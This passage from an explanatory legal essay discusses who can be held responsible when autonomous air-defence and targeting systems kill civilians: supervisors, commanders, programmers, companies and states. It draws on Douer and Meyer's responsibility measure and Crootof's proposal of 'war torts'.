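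Bo's more recent example is Lavender, an Israeli system that only suggests targets. A human was formally in the loop, but a source told the Israeli magazine *+972* that personnel spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Bo also quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in an air strike can blame someone else. The analyst blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander blames the analyst's information. When software is involved, both can blame that too.

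Heller (2025) closed the exchange with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to Bo and two other critics, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic.

Heller's comparison works well for the requirement of a guilty mind. The supervisor who dismissed the alarm and the one who had two seconds would probably be just as innocent of a war crime if they had fired a manual weapon on the same evidence. The comparison works less well for omissions, where moving a person from in the loop to on the loop creates part of the gap. A gunner who recognizes an airliner and fires has clearly performed an act. A supervisor who recognizes it and lets an automatic weapon fire may have a defence under the Rome Statute that the gunner lacks, even though he knew as much and could have prevented the deaths just as easily.

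### No trials so far

No court appears to have tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. Bo wrote in May 2025 that there had been no prosecutions involving such weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems, and none seems to have followed. The trials over the Tehran shootdown are not an exception, because an operator launched those missiles himself.

Bo looks to accidents involving aircraft and self-driving cars for guidance. In some aviation cases, the pilot remained responsible even as automation took over more of the flying. Gaeta cites a Tesla driver convicted in California over a 2019 crash in which his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. She suggests Autopilot made no difference to his guilt because he still had a duty to watch the road. If courts treat weapons supervisors the same way, they may pay too little attention to whether the supervisor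 could have stopped the weapon.

A national court or court-martial is more likely than the ICC to hear the first case. The ICC's Statute directs it towards the gravest crimes, particularly those committed as part of a plan or on a large scale, and a single mistaken shot by a junior operator rarely fits that description. National or military prosecutors might prefer a charge such as dereliction of duty, which doesn't require proof that anyone attacked civilians. Charging a superior would raise a different problem because, as Spadaro points out, command responsibility requires a crime by a punishable human subordinate.

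Several scholars have proposed changing the law before such a case arises. According to Coco, Jens David Ohlin has proposed an offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. It would cover the supervisor who suspected that the target was an airliner and didn't check, without treating him as an intentional killer of civilians. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider punishing negligence, or even imposing strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes an offence of negligent deployment, which concerns the decision to use the weapon.

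Coco hopes that a lower standard would make operators more careful. He cites research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but notes that the finding is disputed. Accountability made no significant difference to the pilots Mosier studied. Fear of prosecution could also make supervisors stop weapons that are working correctly, whereas the penalties Jensen and Sharp propose might have the opposite effect. If a wrong strike and a wrong stop would do equal harm, a supervisor should stop the weapon when he thinks the strike is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If fear of prison makes him count a wrong strike as twice as bad, that threshold falls to 33%, and some of the missiles he lets through will hit his own side.

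Strict liability would be harshest on supervisors with the least time to act. Prosecutors would not have to prove what a supervisor was thinking, so the supervisor with two seconds could be convicted for a strike he had no chance to prevent, unless lawmakers kept Bo's requirement of capacity in the new offence.

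## Who else can be responsible

A law that convicted a supervisor who had two seconds to act would make him what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it can similarly absorb the blame. According to EPIC, an organization of ethnographers who work in industry, this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

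In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof takes an example from a draft of Elish's paper. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 stalled, its wings no longer producing enough lift, and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. The stall alarm went silent while the stall was too severe for it to measure. Whenever the pilot took the right steps and the stall eased, the alarm sounded again, as if he were making things worse. Blaming only the pilot would overlook the alarm's part in the crash.

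But some operators do have control, and a supervisor with real power to stop a weapon should answer for not using it. Crootof counts this among the easy cases. If a commander learns in real time that a weapon is about to commit a war crime and doesn't act, a court could presume that she is wilfully contributing to it. Crootof's hard case is a supervisor who lacks the information, time or means to call off the attack. The ICRC requires nearly the same three things for effective supervision, so someone can accept Elish's argument and still want to punish a supervisor who had all three.

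A person who deserves blame can still get too much of it. Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, was streaming a video and had time to brake. But she was the only person convicted over the crash, even though Uber had contributed to it.

### Measuring the supervisor's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) set out the entropy-based measure of a person's contribution that they later tested in the laboratory. They distinguish role responsibility, which is a person's duties, from causal responsibility, which is the person's actual influence on what happens. Someone in a moral crumple zone has a lot of role responsibility but little causal responsibility.

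Their general formula for causal responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*<sub>1</sub> … *Y<sub>m</sub>*, *Y<sub>a</sub>*, *Y<sub>s</sub>*) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is what the person and the machine together end up doing. *Y*<sub>1</sub> to *Y<sub>m</sub>* are the machine's measurements, *Y<sub>a</sub>* is its analysis and *Y<sub>s</sub>* is the action it selects. As before, *H* is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. If the supervisor always has the last word, this reduces to the simpler formula given earlier, which can be calculated as

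Resp(*Z*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*),

where *X* is the supervisor's choice to engage or abort and *Y* is the machine's classification.

Suppose a weapon classifies 20 of 100 tracks as missiles. The supervisor aborts 2 of those 20 engagements and leaves the other 80 tracks alone. The entropy of the machine's classifications, *H*(*Y*), is 0.722 bits. The weapon engages 18 tracks, so the entropy of the final actions, *H*(*X*), is 0.680 bits. Three combinations of classification and action occur, with frequencies of 18, 2 and 80 in 100, so *H*(*X*,*Y*) is 0.816 bits. The supervisor's share is (0.816 − 0.722) / 0.680, or about 14%.

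The formula measures how often and how unpredictably the supervisor changes the outcome, but not whether he was right to change it. If the two tracks he aborted were airliners and the other 18 were missiles, he made no mistakes and scores 14%. He gets the same score if he aborted attacks on two missiles and let the weapon destroy two airliners.

The score is also an average over many engagements, whereas a court has to judge one. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that applies to a single past event and gives each person a score of 1 / (*N* + 1). *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide the outcome. A supervisor who could have stopped the shot alone, and had time to, scores 1. If two people both had to press a button to stop it and neither did, each scores a half, because one other person would have had to act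 differently.

The same supervisor can therefore have a 14% share of responsibility on average and full causal responsibility for one particular shot. Elish's argument is most persuasive when a person's usual influence is small, but a prosecutor will concentrate on the one shot that the supervisor could have stopped. Douer and Meyer prefer the average because they want to help designers predict how much a future operator will contribute. A court could use the average as evidence of how the job worked, but would still need to know what the supervisor could have done in the seconds before that shot.

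### What students contributed and what they felt

In the first of Douer and Meyer's two experiments, 60 students acted as factory quality inspectors, who saw each item as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. An automated aid showed a red light for items it classified as defective and a green light for the rest. The researchers made half the students poor judges by increasing the overlap, and every student worked with both a poor aid and a good one. Working alone, a poor judge or aid could classify about 69% of items correctly, and a good one about 87%.

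The researchers calculated the share that an ideal decision-maker would contribute, then measured what the students actually contributed. They also asked the students to rate from 1 to 7 how much they felt they had contributed.

| | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor judge, poor aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor judge, good aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
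| Good judge, poor aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good judge, good aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' feelings followed the same order as their measured shares, but seem to have depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. Poor judges with a good aid were furthest from the ideal share. They contributed nearly four times that share, and would have done better by following the light every time. A larger human share can therefore mean worse decisions, which is a problem if the share is used to measure meaningful control.

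The students rated the responsibility of another person in the same position about the same as their own. This is weak evidence against Elish, because nobody had been hurt and the students weren't judging someone who had made a fatal mistake.

In a second experiment, 30 students who were poor at telling defective items from intact ones used two good aids. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other caught nearly every defective item but also showed a red light for 65% of the intact ones. The students' calculated share of responsibility rose from 12% with the first aid to 73% with the second, and their measured share rose from 43% to 85%. A weapon's programmers could have a similar effect by setting very broad criteria for classifying a target as a missile, as Patriot's programmers did for anti-radiation missiles. The supervisor would then have to sort out many more false targets,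 so his share would depend partly on a choice the programmers made years earlier.

The model ignores time, which makes it hard to apply to air defence. It can give in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervisors the same score, since both have the same information and the final say. The students could study each rectangle for 30 seconds, while a supervisor might have eight seconds. The calculated shares also assume that the person knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best use of that knowledge.

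A low score doesn't clear a supervisor of moral or legal blame. A supervisor with a 14% share may have recognized an airliner and deliberately let the weapon fire. But Douer and Meyer hope their measure can expose cases in which people face legal liability after contributing very little. In such cases, a low score is a good reason to investigate everyone else who shaped the decision.

### The commander who enabled the mode

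Suppose that during a war, an air defence battery in automatic mode classifies an airliner as a missile. A fault alarm sounds ten seconds before launch, but only one in eleven such alarms is real, so the supervisor assumes this one is false. The battery destroys the airliner and kills everyone aboard. The supervisor is probably not guilty of a war crime, but the commander who enabled the automatic mode, the company that wrote the software, or the state that owns the battery may be responsible.

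Prosecutors could charge the commander for his own decision to enable the mode. They would have to prove that he intended an unlawful attack or, where the law allows it, that he was reckless. Crootof's example of recklessness is someone who deploys a weapon in a city when it can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. If the commander knew that the battery had already mistaken several airliners for missiles and left it on beneath an air route, the case would be strong. It would be much weaker if he knew only that the alarm was usually false, because that would show that supervision was poor, but not that the weapon was likely to fire at an airliner.

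The other possible charge is command responsibility. Prosecutors must show that a subordinate committed a crime, that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, and that the superior knew or had reason to know of the crime but didn't take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argues that command responsibility would never be available for a machine's actions. A machine has no intentions, so it can't commit the underlying crime. Prosecutors might treat the human supervisor as the subordinate instead, but the supervisor in this case probably committed no crime either. If he had recognized the airliner and let the weapon fire, the commander might be liable for failing to prevent or punish his crime. Command responsibility is therefore most useful when the supervisor is already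 guilty of a crime.

Human Rights Watch also argues that control is a problem, since a commander can't punish a machine and may not be able to stop it in time. It is mainly concerned with weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and it treats Phalanx and Iron Dome as precursors to them. The argument is weaker for a supervised battery, because the commander could have insisted on a better alarm or switched off the automatic mode.

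The knowledge requirement may be easier to meet for a machine's unlawful act than for a soldier's. In 2008, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander must have had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about other robots of the same model. It often should, because two batteries running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence of what another soldier will do. But the warning has to reach the commander, and the Patriot report of false tracks in Jordan never reached the units in Kuwait. Commanders who never received any alarming information aren't liable for negligently failing to find out.

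Several scholars want to adapt command responsibility by treating the weapon as the subordinate. Geoffrey Corn would extend liability to the officials who procure a weapon. Crootof objects that these proposals amount to making negligence a war crime. Fatal accidents are common in war, she argues, so every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutions would either look political or never happen. This seems overstated, because an offence limited to gross negligence would spare most commanders. By her own account, many states already punish negligent killing, and in 2016 at least two, Azerbaijan and the Netherlands, allowed prosecutions for negligent war crimes.

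A conviction would send the commander to prison but might bring the families little money. The International Criminal Court can order a convicted person to pay reparations, but its first reparations decisions provided only for collective remedies. A commander is also unlikely to be able to compensate the families of a planeload of passengers.

### The company and its programmers

To convict a programmer of a war crime, prosecutors would have to show that he contributed to the attack intentionally or recklessly. Someone who wrote software to target civilians would be guilty, but a programmer who used broad criteria so that the battery wouldn't miss a real missile probably would not. It may also be hard to identify who made the decision, because teams write these programs and there may be no one on the team who understands the whole program.

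In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) find it unclear when a developer's work would amount to taking part in a war crime. They add that a weapon's digital logs could make it easier to trace a decision to the people who made it. A log might show that the battery applied its criteria exactly as written, and investigators would then look to whoever had approved those criteria.

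The families would have a better chance of compensation if they could sue the company. They would have to prove that the battery was defective, either because it didn't work as designed or because the design was bad. Human Rights Watch expects this to be difficult, partly because the software is complex and there may be no comparable weapon with a safer design. But sometimes there is a safer alternative, such as the narrower criteria that the RAF inquiry into the Tornado shootdown identified. In our case, the families could point to a more accurate alarm, if one was available.

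In the United States, people who sue a weapon's manufacturer would probably lose before trial. According to Human Rights Watch's 2015 account, a contractor is immune if it followed the government's specifications and didn't deliberately mislead the military. Contractors are also immune from civil claims over wartime acts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the whole case, so the companies never faced a jury like the one in *Benavides* that held Tesla responsible for a third of the harm.

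There is a reasonable argument for some immunity. The company shouldn't have to pay if the military knowingly chose a battery with a higher risk of hitting an airliner in exchange for a lower risk of missing a missile. But a company may know much more than its customer about how often an alarm fails, and immunity for wartime acts can protect it even if it withheld that information. The families would also have no other American defendant to sue, because the military is immune from suits over combat, policy decisions such as its choice of weapons, and acts committed abroad.

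### The state and "war torts"

Under international law, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution would be easy here, because the battery belonged to the state's armed forces. The rules on state responsibility don't require fault unless the breached obligation does. Bo and colleagues describe state responsibility as a collective form of responsibility, which suits a decision spread over many people and several years.

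The difficulty is proving a breach, because lawyers disagree about whether destroying an airliner by honest mistake violates the ban on attacking civilians. The families might do better to look for an earlier breach, since states also have peacetime duties meant to prevent violations. Bo and colleagues include training, supervision and legal advice among the measures a state may have to take. A state that gave its supervisor such a poor alarm, and never taught him when to believe it, might have broken one of these duties before the airliner took off. But states haven't agreed on how much human supervision the law requires, so the result would be hard to predict.

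If the families' government won, the other state would owe full reparation, which normally means money when people have died, but nobody would go to prison. In the *Vincennes* case, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault.

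Crootof proposes the term "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war that make a state responsible, whether or not anyone committed a crime. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can seek compensation. She would impose strict liability for autonomous weapons, so victims' families wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been careless. She compares using these weapons to other lawful but very dangerous activities, whose risks nobody can eliminate by taking care.

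Strict liability would also give a state a reason to use automatic modes less. In the earlier illustration, the expected number of false engagements was 0.595 for a ship that left automatic fire on for a whole deployment and 0.1 for one that enabled it only in combat. If each false engagement cost $60 million in compensation, limiting automatic fire to combat would cut the expected bill from about $36 million to $6 million. Under a negligence rule, a navy that had taken reasonable care might owe nothing in either case, and so have no financial reason to switch the mode off.

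Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation "is not the same as accountability", because it neither punishes the people responsible nor deters future harm. The objection about punishment is sound, but the one about deterrence is less convincing, since a state that must pay for every mistake has a reason to prevent them. Still, $30 million might not do much to deter a rich state at war. Crootof also thinks governments would accept responsibility more readily if it didn't imply moral guilt. The United States offered to compensate the families of Flight 655 about a week after the shootdown, but wouldn't accept Iran's description of it as a crime.

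A new rule would still need a court to apply it. As of April 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN member states accepted the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia, China and France did not. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims whose governments were unwilling to. The states that use these weapons most would have to agree to the tribunal, though they have the most to lose from it.

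Applying strict liability only to autonomous weapons would also make it very important to establish whether a person or the weapon fired. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled Flight 655 as an F-14, but Fogarty's inquiry found that sailors did. A government could avoid strict liability by arguing that its supervisor had approved the shot, so it would have an incentive to exaggerate his control, which would put him back in the moral crumple zone. W. Michael Reisman's broader proposal, which Crootof cites, would avoid this problem by making states compensate civilians for unintended injuries even if nobody had violated the law of war. It would also cost states much more, so they would be less likely to accept it.
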